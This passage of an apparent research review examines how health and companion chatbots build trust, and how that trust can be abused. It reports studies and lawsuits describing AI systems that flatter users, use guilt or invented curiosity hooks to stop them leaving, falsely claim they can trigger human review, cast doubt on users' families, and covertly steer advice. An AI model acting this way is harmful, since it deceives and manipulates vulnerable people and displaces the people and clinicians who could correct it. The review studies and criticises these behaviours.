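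The researchers then tested whether a robot could be friendly without claiming to have feelings. They showed 121 people videos of three versions of Pepper guiding an actor who played a patient with arthritis. A human-like version acted as if it were pleased to meet her and shared her feelings. A more honest version mentioned that people had built and programmed it, said that other patients found the exercises hard too, and suggested that her therapist would be impressed. A plain version gave the exercises without social conversation.

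| Rating (1 to 5) | Plain | Honest | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.52 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Goodwill | 3.06 | 3.72 | 3.90 |
| Likeability | 3.31 | 3.87 | 4.02 |

The honest version was almost as likeable as the human-like one, and viewers trusted the two about equally. More than half (67 of 120) thought the human-like version would be the most motivating, but about a third chose the honest one, often because it seemed more genuine. Designers may therefore lose little by choosing the honest version. However, viewers only rated videos, and in the exercise experiment ratings like these did not predict how much people exercised.

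### Disagreeing with the user and her friends

Trust could also help an agent tell people things they do not want to hear. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) cites research on human relationships in which emotional trust survived short-term problems and errors better than trust based on competence. If the same is true of agents, Elena might forgive hers for telling her that garlic cannot replace her tablets, whereas she would close an app she had no feelings about.

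Elena's agent could also help her resist pressure from other people. In Asch's experiments, and in the more recent one with panels of AIs, a single dissenter often made people less likely to follow the majority. If everyone in her online group recommends garlic, an agent that disagrees would make her less alone in her doubts.

There is little evidence that this requires rapport. In the conspiracy experiments, relevant facts persuaded even people with fairly low trust in AI, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that flattery made criticism easier to accept. An agent with good evidence about garlic might therefore persuade Elena without weeks of friendly conversation first.

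Agreement can also win people's trust. In Cheng's experiments, people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side. If Elena trusts her agent because it usually agrees with her, she may stop trusting it when it objects to the garlic. Training a model to sound warm can also make it more likely to endorse a user's mistaken belief, so it may not object at all.

People may also judge an agent harshly when it does more than give its opinion. In another experiment, Jorgenson and colleagues asked 300 US adults to read about Robert, an elderly patient whose medical history suggested that he was suicidal, in an abusive relationship or carrying a contagious disease. In the story, either a nurse or a virtual assistant then sought outside help or reported the illness. Participants rated the same action about one point less ethical on a seven-point scale when the assistant took it. They more often described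 the nurse as caring and the assistant as fair or impartial.

Jorgenson and colleagues suggest that an assistant may be less able than a nurse to keep a patient's goodwill after such an intervention. But Robert was fictional and had no history with the assistant, and reporting someone is far more drastic than disagreeing about a supplement. A long relationship might soften the patient's reaction or make the intervention feel like a betrayal.

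### Starting from the user's own goals

An agent has less need to use guilt or false promises if it helps people do what they already want to do. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, works this way. The counsellor asks what the client wants and what stands in the way, repeats the client's own reasons for changing, and usually asks permission before giving advice.

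Elena might tell such an agent that the tablets make her too tired to work in her garden. The agent could ask what matters most to her, and she might say she wants to stay well enough to keep gardening. It could offer to help her prepare questions for her doctor about the tiredness. They would then be discussing how she could have both lower blood pressure and more energy, and a message about how hurt the agent would be if she stopped taking the tablets would add nothing useful.

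Maalouly, Rossi and Rossi (2026), in *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare*, make a similar case for starting from what the user wants. They argue that nobody can impose a lasting change in behaviour on someone else, so an agent should find out how ready each person is to change. One model they discuss distinguishes people who are not considering a change, are thinking about it, are preparing for it, have recently made it, or have kept it up for more than six months. In their example, the agent suggests a ten-minute walk after lunch to a user who is thinking about exercise but has no time. A user who was not considering exercise would need a different conversation.

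Maalouly and colleagues have not tested this proposed design on patients, and their own examples show how easily manipulation can return. In one, the agent tells a teacher who wants to stop smoking that a short breathing exercise between marking papers "worked for colleagues". Unless the agent has evidence about those colleagues, it has invented a peer group, even though the teacher chose the goal.

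Knowing someone's goals and fears also makes that person easier to exploit. A manipulative agent could begin with the same sympathetic questions as an honest one. Maalouly and colleagues warn that an agent might use what it knows about a depressed user to promote an unproven supplement.

A user's goal can also conflict with her health. If Elena most wants to stop taking tablets, an agent that just adopts her goal will help her stop. A counsellor would usually look for other things she cares about and draw her attention to those. This may be good for her, but it still steers her. It respects her judgement only if the agent is open about what it recommends and answers her honestly about the side effects.

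Using motivational interviewing does not guarantee good care either. The makers of the mental health app Wysa list it among the app's techniques, according to Moylan and Doherty (2025), in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. The researchers asked eight people who worked or volunteered in mental health and social care to try Wysa and the companion chatbot Replika while playing a client. The testers gave both chatbots medium to low trust scores and found their care generic and some of their replies potentially harmful. They also worried that users could become dependent or be open to manipulation, because trust is so central to therapy. The study was too small and its trials too short to show how often these problems occur, and it did not test motivational interviewing separately.

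### Trust from reliability and trust from style

Elena might trust her agent because its answers have repeatedly turned out to be right, or because it is kind to her. Shang and colleagues call trust in an agent's ability, reliability and honesty cognitive trust, and trust based on its apparent care and goodwill affective trust. Cognitive trust protects her only if she has good evidence for it, but an agent can seem reliable because of its style even when she has no such evidence.

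Shang and colleagues showed 44 people short conversations in which two chatbots replied to a lonely user. On a seven-point scale, people rated the more caring chatbot 0.95 points higher for affective trust and 0.80 points higher for cognitive trust, which covered qualities such as competence and reliability, although they had not seen either chatbot's record. The higher cognitive rating may have been reasonable, since sympathy may be part of a competent reply to someone who is lonely, but a sympathetic reply doesn't show that the chatbot knows which drugs are safe to take together.

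In a larger experiment, 168 people read conversations about a faulty Wi-Fi connection and a personal conflict, in which the researchers varied how competent and how caring the chatbot seemed. A caring manner made little difference to people's overall trust when the chatbot seemed competent, but raised it considerably when the chatbot seemed less competent and people had less reason to trust it. Shang and colleagues advise designers to build trust through emotion only for systems that are already reliable and accurate.

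The videos of Pepper showed a similar effect. All three versions gave the same kind of exercise guidance, but viewers thought the friendlier ones should have more responsibility for monitoring the patient. The average ratings, out of 5, were 2.34 for the plain version, 2.71 for the honest one and 2.94 for the human-like one. Honesty about being a machine reduced this unearned trust but did not remove it. Viewers still wanted the human therapist to have more responsibility than any of the robots, so they did not trust the robots blindly.

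VentureBeat's *The power of persuasion*, an article about Google DeepMind research, lists mirroring users and claiming to share their interests among the ways AI systems build trust and rapport. A developer can add either behavior to an agent without making its advice more accurate.

Trust that survives mistakes also has a drawback. Elena's affection for her agent may stop her from abandoning it after one error, which is useful if the agent is nearly always right. But if it is often wrong, the same affection may keep her following its advice long after its errors should have given her reason to stop.

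### A hypothetical example

A calculation with invented numbers shows when greater trust would help. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 95 good and 5 bad, and users follow half of each kind. The table shows what happens if rapport raises the share that users follow to 60%, and what happens if it also makes the agent less accurate.

| Situation | Good recommendations followed | Bad recommendations followed |
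|---|---|---|
| No rapport: 5 bad, users follow 50% | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Rapport: 5 bad, users follow 60% | 57 | 3 |
| Rapport and less accuracy: 15 bad, users follow 60% | 51 | 9 |

If building rapport doesn't change a chatbot's accuracy, users follow 9.5 more good recommendations and 0.5 more bad ones. Rapport is then worth having unless a bad recommendation does more than 19 times as much harm as a good one does good. That is possible in medicine, where the harm from one dangerous drug combination can outweigh the benefit of many reminders to go for a walk.

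If the number of bad recommendations also rises to 15, users follow only 3.5 more good ones and 6.5 more bad ones. If a good recommendation helps as much as a bad one harms, rapport does more harm than good once more than 12.5 of the 100 are bad. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warm, the models' error rate on medical questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. The same rise would take this agent from 5 bad recommendations to 13.6, just past the limit. Exam questions differ from personal advice, so the real loss of accuracy could be smaller or larger.

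The calculation also assumes that users follow good and bad advice equally often. If trusting users followed 60% of the good recommendations but only 20% of the bad ones, they would follow 51 good and 3 bad even with the less accurate agent. They would have to reject at least five of every six bad recommendations to follow no more of them than they did without rapport.

Trust alone is unlikely to make people this selective. In the experiment with factual questions, warmth seemed to increase acceptance of right and wrong suggestions about equally. As an agent becomes less accurate, its users' protection depends more on whether they can still tell good advice from bad.

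## How a trusted relationship can be abused

Elena's agent could also put her at risk without giving her any bad advice. Suppose it tells her over several months that it will keep an eye on her blood pressure, that it understands her better than most people do, and that it will miss her when she logs off. No single message would alarm a reader, but together they could lead Elena to expect medical supervision that does not exist, confide in fewer people and feel guilty about leaving. Whoever controls the agent could also use her trust to sell her something.

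### Mistaking the agent for a clinician

In research ethics, a therapeutic misconception is a trial participant's mistaken belief that the study exists to treat them personally. In *Fatal deception*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026) applies the term to people who misunderstand what a chatbot is for, overestimate its ability to treat them and underestimate its limits.

People can make this mistake without thinking that the agent is human. Elena may know that her agent is software but still assume that it compares each reading with her medical history, and that someone will phone her if a reading is dangerous. If she logs a very high reading and the agent replies, "Thanks for telling me, I'll keep an eye on that," she may put off calling her doctor. A nurse who said the same thing would have a duty to act on the reading. Bélisle-Pipon describes a case in which ChatGPT insisted to an extremely distressed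 user that it could trigger a human review. OpenAI later confirmed that users cannot trigger one through ChatGPT.

Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents*, contrast trust in a doctor with expectations of a machine. Patients don't usually calculate whether each piece of medical advice is worth following, because they trust the profession and the institutions behind it. A chatbot may have no such institution behind it, so its users have reason to ask only how reliable it is. The researchers think it isn't rational to trust a chatbot to care about one's recovery, because it doesn't care about anything.

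This contrast is sharpest for a chatbot that works without human supervision. Staff stepped in over safety concerns during Therabot's trial, so users would have been partly right to think someone was watching. Elena may be unable to tell whether her chatbot is supervised, since both kinds can sound equally attentive.

Two lawsuits from 2026 allege serious harm to people who relied on ChatGPT for medical advice. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive, and that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In the other, covered in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay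 care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Both complaints concern bad advice as well as misplaced trust, so even if every allegation is true, it would be hard to say how much the relationship contributed to the harm.

### When the agent displaces other people

Neacșu (2026), in *AI in Psychotherapy*, describes how a user might come to depend on an agent. The agent is always available and remembers personal details, so it begins to feel familiar and reliable. She turns to it whenever she is upset and gets comfort at once, so she has less practice at calming herself. Other people, who are sometimes busy or disagree with her, may then seem harder to deal with.

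This account is plausible, but it comes from a review that did not search the literature systematically. The closest experimental evidence, from the trials of relationship-seeking models and the study of sycophantic AI and close relationships, covers only three or four weeks, which is too short to show whether people lost friends or stopped seeing their doctors.

If Elena talks only to her agent, nobody else can tell her that garlic is a bad idea or notice that she looks ill. She might also miss a chance to become less afraid of other people's reactions. Herbener and colleagues discuss the "corrective emotional experience", in which someone expects contempt but meets kindness. A man who is ashamed of his depression may learn from a sympathetic therapist that people do not despise him for it. He may find it easier to tell a chatbot because he does not expect it to judge him, but for the same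 reason, telling it may teach him little about how people would react.

Some of the lawsuits allege that ChatGPT turned users against people who were trying to help them. One concerns a 23-year-old man who died by suicide. According to Bélisle-Pipon's summary of the complaint, ChatGPT described loving texts from the man's father as "emotional optics maneuvering". Another complaint alleges that ChatGPT advised a 32-year-old woman to turn away police after her worried family had requested a welfare check. If these accounts are accurate, ChatGPT was casting doubt on the people around the user, which is one of the eight manipulative cues in Akbulut's experiments. A health agent that did this would be especially dangerous because it would discredit the people best placed to correct its mistakes.

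An agent can also direct users to other people, as the chatbot in the Chinese vaccine trial did when it led more parents to consult a health professional. Whether an agent displaces other people therefore depends partly on how attached users become and partly on what it encourages them to do.

### Guilt and curiosity at the goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, provide the clearest evidence of emotional pressure in products that people already use. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, 12% to 23% included a goodbye. People were more likely to say goodbye the more messages they had sent, so the most engaged users give an app the most chances to respond to a goodbye.

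The researchers tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user in 200 conversations with each app. After four exchanges, the model sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two researchers classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

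The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one. Its replies show that a supportive chatbot can let users end a conversation without manipulating them, but one app is too little evidence that health agents are generally safe.

The other five apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers benefit when people stay longer. That does not prove the makers designed the replies to keep people from leaving. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, and a possessive reply may sometimes be part of the role.

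De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They asked 1,161 US adults to talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
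| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Remark that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The plea, which read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", added the least time. The hint worked by making people curious. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, as people complained to the chatbot or corrected it. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed longer.

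Many people who kept talking after saying goodbye did so only to leave politely. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the participants said again that they were going, and 43% gave a polite reply. One answered the chatbot's plea to stay with "You take care of yourself too". This fits the earlier finding that people apply social rules to computers. However, participants had said goodbye only because the researchers told them to, and people with a real reason to leave might not stay to reassure a chatbot.

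In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. An app can therefore delay people's departure without first building much of a relationship. But Elena might spend months with her agent, and this experiment tested curiosity, not guilt. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to have little effect in a brief chat, because it usually arises between people who are already close. It is still unknown whether guilt would have more effect on someone who had grown fond of an agent.

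Obvious pressure may drive users away. When 1,137 other people read one of the exchanges, the plea raised their average intention to stop using such an app from 46 to 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The hint, which had kept people longest, did not raise it. A company that wanted to avoid complaints could therefore stop using guilt but continue to use curiosity. Curiosity could be hard to resist in a health agent. If Elena says goodnight and the agent replies, "Before you go, I noticed something about your readings," she will almost certainly stay. The agent is manipulating her if it has noticed nothing, or if it has held the information back to keep her there.

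### Who the agent works for

An agent might recommend a supplement to Elena because the evidence supports it or because the manufacturer has paid, and trusting the agent does not help her tell which. Akbulut's experiments with a hidden goal of this kind provide little evidence about what a trusted agent could sell, because the participants had only just met the chatbot.

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. In 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). By October, the service covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

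OpenAI has loosened its rules on health advertising in ChatGPT. In its original test, described in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics, and said it would expand responsibly. In August, Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company had begun to accept some health advertisers and had changed its rules four times since March. OpenAI's help pages now say that health companies may advertise if they meet strict criteria, but that no ads will appear near conversations about personal health or mental health. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) also describes safeguards meant to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts.

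Health organisations are already preparing to use the service. Pennic (2026) reports in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* that WebMD Ignite began offering ChatGPT advertising to US health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics) in November.

How well these rules protect people depends on what OpenAI counts as a health conversation. The University of Sydney article *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) criticised the original commitment for leaving this vague. The boundary is hard to draw because someone like Elena, asking for low-salt recipes, could be asking because of her heart or just looking for something to cook.

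OpenAI also says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see people's chats. If it keeps to this, companies cannot pay for the agent's recommendations, which would be the most dangerous arrangement. But a user who trusts the answer may still think better of the ad beside it, even if the ad is clearly labelled.

A lawsuit accused Perplexity, Meta and Google of disclosing chatbot transcripts to help target advertising (Batt, 2026, *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis*). The plaintiff withdrew it, so the court did not decide whether the accusation was true.

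A company can also profit from trust without an outside advertiser, by selling users more of the relationship. A 48-year-old Canadian businessman alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. According to his complaint, it told him that a paid subscription would "remove friction and let us collaborate almost like lab partners", and he bought one. Bélisle-Pipon reports that the man asked more than 50 times whether he sounded delusional and that ChatGPT reassured him.

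### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

In August 2025 the family of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it took care. The same day, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, such as easier access to emergency services. The company wrote that its priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse" (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

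Seven more suits followed that November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the suits allege that OpenAI knowingly released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

California has since coordinated many of the cases in a single San Francisco court. In July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years. In August the judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). A related suit over the suicide of a man who had killed his mother is proceeding in federal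 court, after a judge refused in April to pause it (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight other states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also argue that the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

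The allegations remain unproven. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that ChatGPT caused the harm, which will depend on the facts of each case, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). It is also unclear whether strict product liability applies, because courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product.

### What court filings show about frequency

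A complaint that quotes authentic chat logs can show some of what a chatbot told a user. Researchers rarely see long conversations between chatbots and people in crisis, so the filings may reveal failures that short tests miss. But lawyers choose the quotations to support their case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, describes the motion to combine the cases as "a partisan presentation".

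Bélisle-Pipon treats the seven lawsuits from November 2025 as support for a warning he and a colleague published in 2023. However, all seven cite that paper. The lawyers may have described events in its terms, so the match between the theory and the complaints is weaker evidence than it looks.

The number of lawsuits is a very poor measure of how often such harm occurs. Most people who are harmed never sue, and some who do sue might have come to the same harm without a chatbot. The filings also leave out everyone helped by a similar conversation.

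OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users are at risk, but not how many the chatbot harms. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the first rate still held a year later, when ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, it would mean 1.8 million people a week. To learn how ChatGPT affects them, researchers would have to follow a representative sample of these users and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

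### Who is most exposed

The lawsuits involve people of very different ages and circumstances. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced a suit in October over the death of a 15-year-old. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The Canadian businessman, by contrast, reportedly had no history of mental illness. Plaintiffs are not a representative sample, so these cases cannot show which group faces the greatest risk.

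Lonely people may be more exposed to harm from a chatbot they trust. Lonelier users of the therapy chatbot Clare reported especially strong bonds with it, and Neacșu suggests that constant responsiveness may be most comforting to people who are lonely, traumatised or insecure in their relationships. People without easy access to a clinician, such as many uninsured adults, may also be more exposed, because they may have nobody qualified to notice a mistake.

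Vulnerability can also be temporary. Someone may use a chatbot sensibly for years and then come to depend on it after a bereavement or a frightening diagnosis. A warm model may make more mistakes when a user sounds sad, so this is a bad time to rely on one. A company that looked only for children and people with a psychiatric diagnosis would miss many of those at risk.

### Doctors and friends have this power too

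A doctor can make a patient feel guilty for refusing a drug, and a friend can discourage her from seeing anyone else. Human advisers can also have conflicts of interest. A surgeon may earn more by operating, and a private therapist loses income when a client no longer needs help. If people accept these risks in human relationships, it may seem unfair to hold chatbots to a higher standard.

A manipulative doctor can harm only their own patients, but a single change to a popular model can alter what millions of people read. A company can also find out which kind of pressure works best. De Freitas and colleagues compared five manipulative goodbyes with a neutral one in a one-day experiment, and a company could do the same with its own users.

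Chatbots are also available at any hour, unlike therapists and friends. This can help someone who is distressed at night, but it can also remove the gaps between conversations that give a person time to reconsider or ask someone else. A chatbot can then keep reinforcing the same idea for hours.

Clinicians, unlike chatbots, have a duty to act in the patient's interest and, as Herbener and colleagues note, may have to warn others if a patient talks of harming someone. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, denies that it had a duty to warn and argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Friends do not have a clinician's duties either, but they often know the user's family and may raise the alarm.

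It can also be harder to hold anyone accountable for a chatbot than for a doctor, whom a patient can report to a licensing body. Herbener and colleagues warn of a "responsibility gap", in which neither the programmer, the manufacturer nor the operator is responsible for the harm an autonomous system causes. The lawsuits are partly an attempt to close this gap by holding the company responsible for its product.

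Chatbots are in one respect easier to hold to account than people. A chatbot conversation leaves a full transcript, while pressure from a doctor or friend usually happens in private and leaves no record. Researchers can also say goodbye to the same app 200 times and count the manipulative replies, which they couldn't do with a therapist. But outsiders who test an app this way see only how it treats a new user. To learn how it treats someone like Elena after six months, they would need her or the company to provide her transcripts.

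## Safeguards that keep trust in proportion

Designers can aim for calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how reliable the agent is. If Elena's agent is reliable about walking but unreliable about drug interactions, her trust would be calibrated if she followed its exercise plans but asked a pharmacist before adding a supplement. A designer who instead wants her to trust the agent as much as possible has little reason to tell her where it is weak.

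A good safeguard reduces bad reliance (following wrong advice) without reducing good reliance (following right advice). The hypothetical agent in the earlier calculation made 95 good recommendations and 5 bad ones, and users who liked it followed 60% of each. Suppose its developer adds a warning to every answer, and users then follow 50% of them. Suppose instead that the warning appears on only ten answers, including four of the five bad ones, and users follow 20% of those ten.

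| Warning | Good recommendations followed | Bad recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 3 |
| On every answer | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| On ten answers, four of them bad | 54.6 | 1.4 |

The selective warning prevents more bad reliance and preserves much more good reliance. But it requires a system that can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, which is far harder than attaching the same warning to every answer.

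### Disclaimers and expressions of doubt

The easiest safeguard to add is a permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about an agent's limits did not change people's trust. Liao and Sundar's warning icon did not change trust either, although people who clicked a button to check the answer became more sceptical. Such notices probably have little effect on either kind of reliance, perhaps because people see the same one whatever they ask.

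The wording of the answer seems to matter more. Metzger and colleagues found that an assertive or hesitant style did affect trust, and other researchers found that it changed how often people thought a model was wrong. Elena's agent could therefore say that it is unsure whether garlic affects her drug, and speak plainly about things it gets right. If it expressed doubt only where it was likely to be wrong, this would mainly reduce her reliance on wrong answers. If it hedged everything, it could also discourage her from taking her tablets. But Manoranjan's tests showed that a model's stated confidence is not yet a reliable guide to whether it is right.

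Explanations can lead users to rely on a chatbot when it is wrong. Degachi and colleagues cite research in which people found ChatGPT's explanations convincing even when they were incorrect. Showing users a second AI that disagrees can cause too little reliance instead, since dissent within AI panels made people less likely to follow good advice as well as bad.

### Getting people to check sources

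Degachi and colleagues tested whether an agent's manner could encourage people to open its sources. They gave 57 people in the EU and the UK a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. Each of its three answers linked to two source pages. One answer included a factual error, but the linked pages were accurate.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a scientific or a friendly version of the agent. The scientific version used statistics and technical terms, describing filtered coffee as "less atherogenic than boiled coffee". The friendly version used emojis and humour, and added that filtered coffee was tastier. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

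Two-thirds of them opened no link at all. The agent's manner alone did not detectably affect how many different links people opened, but those with the friendly agent loaded the source pages more often. People with low health literacy, who struggle to find, understand and use health information, instead checked more with the scientific agent, possibly because they had trouble following it.

These differences are fragile because four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each and the statistical model estimated 17 effects from 57 people. Neither version changed how often people agreed with the agent or how many questions they got right. The study therefore gives no sign that the extra checking reduced either bad or good reliance, though with only three questions per person it could have missed a modest effect.

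Links can also reassure people who never open them. One participant was satisfied because the agent had provided sources, though the participant had not looked at any. Another used chatbots to get information in one place and would have gone to Google for other pages.

Degachi and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which people who clicked a model's links relied on it more appropriately and were more accurate. The clicking may not have caused this, because careful people may both click more and judge better. Visiting ordinary websites also did not clearly help people in Yazan's experiment. If clicking does cause the improvement, it would be an ideal safeguard, because people would reject wrong answers and keep right ones.

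Degachi and colleagues suggest that an agent could vary its persona during a conversation to show how confident it is, so that users check its answers when they most need to. They also acknowledge a tension between making an agent safe and making it accessible. If people with low health literacy check more because an answer is hard to understand, a designer could increase checking by confusing them. Telling them plainly which answers to check with a pharmacist seems kinder, though the study did not test this.

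### Labelling manipulation as it happens

Checking sources will not help much if the facts are right but the agent is using guilt. In an experiment published in October 2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested DISARM, an interface they built to label manipulative tactics during a conversation. After the agent's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags under the replies identify the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. When the user clicks on a reply, the interface highlights the manipulative phrase and explains how it may affect them and what hidden aim it may serve.

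Users can also open a summary, laid out like a nutrition label, that shows how many replies used a tactic. The researchers first tried a permanent side panel with more detail, but the 12 people who tested it rarely used it and found it overwhelming.

In the main experiment, 488 US adults asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics, such as managing their money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to secretly steer people towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. Participants sent seven to ten messages. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a related statement was.

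People who used an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 3.3 points for those who used DISARM (d = 0.50). The DISARM group also thought the chatbot less ethical and less well-meaning, and were less inclined to act on its advice. This is good evidence that labels can reduce bad influence, at least on beliefs and within one sitting. But the experiment tested the whole interface at once, so the opening notice alone might have caused much of the effect.

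Most people did not confront the chatbot. Fewer than 5% of their messages challenged its motives, while about 40% went along with it without resistance. These figures seem to include messages sent before the first warning, so they probably understate how much people resisted after seeing one.

Smith and colleagues did not test DISARM with an honest chatbot, so its effect on justified reliance is unknown. One result suggests a possible drawback. After the researchers revealed the manipulation to all participants, the belief that AI assistants in general have users' interests at heart had fallen further in the DISARM group than in the other group.

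DISARM also had access to the chatbot's plan for each reply, which stated the tactic it had chosen. An outside tool would lack that plan, because a company that wanted to manipulate its users would be unlikely to share it. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human judges agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model barely agreed with them (0.11 at most).

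Even a much better detector could raise many false alarms. Suppose one message in 100 is manipulative, and the detector catches 80% of those but flags 5% of the honest ones. Only about one flag in seven would be correct. Elena might learn to ignore the flags, or come to distrust an agent that was treating her fairly.

People may recognise pressure and still give in to it. Smith and colleagues cite research on disclosure in which people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Elena might see a guilt label on her agent's message and still not want to disappoint the agent. The researchers also worry that an interface with such labels could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative agent, and suggest that the interface should sometimes help them leave.

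### Limits on what the agent claims to be

Designers can also prevent some misplaced trust. An agent that says it has no feelings cannot credibly tell Elena that it will be hurt. The ratings of Winkle's honest robot suggest that this limit may reduce well-placed reliance only slightly.

Lupetti, Hagens and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Embodied Conversational Agents for Healthcare*, tried limiting an agent's apparent expertise. Their 25 participants at Erasmus University Medical Center in the Netherlands were 18 women in a programme for healthy pregnancy and seven male partners. A hidden researcher operated either a text chatbot or Robin, a cartoon woman in a hospital coat. Depending on the version, the agent either attributed its advice to experts, for example by naming someone who recommended 300 grams of vegetables a day, or gave such advice as its own.

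Lupetti and colleagues expected patients to think the agent, Robin, more competent when it cited hospital staff, but the opposite seemed to happen. Five of the six people who met the version that cited nobody were mostly positive, compared with only one of those who met the version that cited staff. Some participants would accept such an agent for routine questions but wanted a nurse for anything serious. The researchers find this encouraging, because limited trust could discourage patients from relying on an agent beyond its abilities.

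The idea is sensible, but the study is weak evidence for it. The version that cited staff was also more formal, made no small talk and kept to a standard set of questions, while the other was caring and asked follow-up questions. Patients may have disliked its manner rather than its references to staff. They spent about five minutes with the agent, and the study didn't test whether they followed good or bad advice afterwards. One person who had used the text chatbot said they felt no real need to change their lifestyle because it could only make suggestions. If the suggestions were sound, that limit on trust made this person rely less on good advice.

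A mental health chatbot with a bounded role can teach coping skills, for instance, but does not pose as a professional, a friend or a partner. Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) included such limits in a 34-item checklist in *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*. In 2024 they applied it to four popular therapy chatbots in OpenAI's store, all customised versions of ChatGPT. They played clients with depression, asked the chatbots "Are you my friend?" and usually ended by saying something suicidal.

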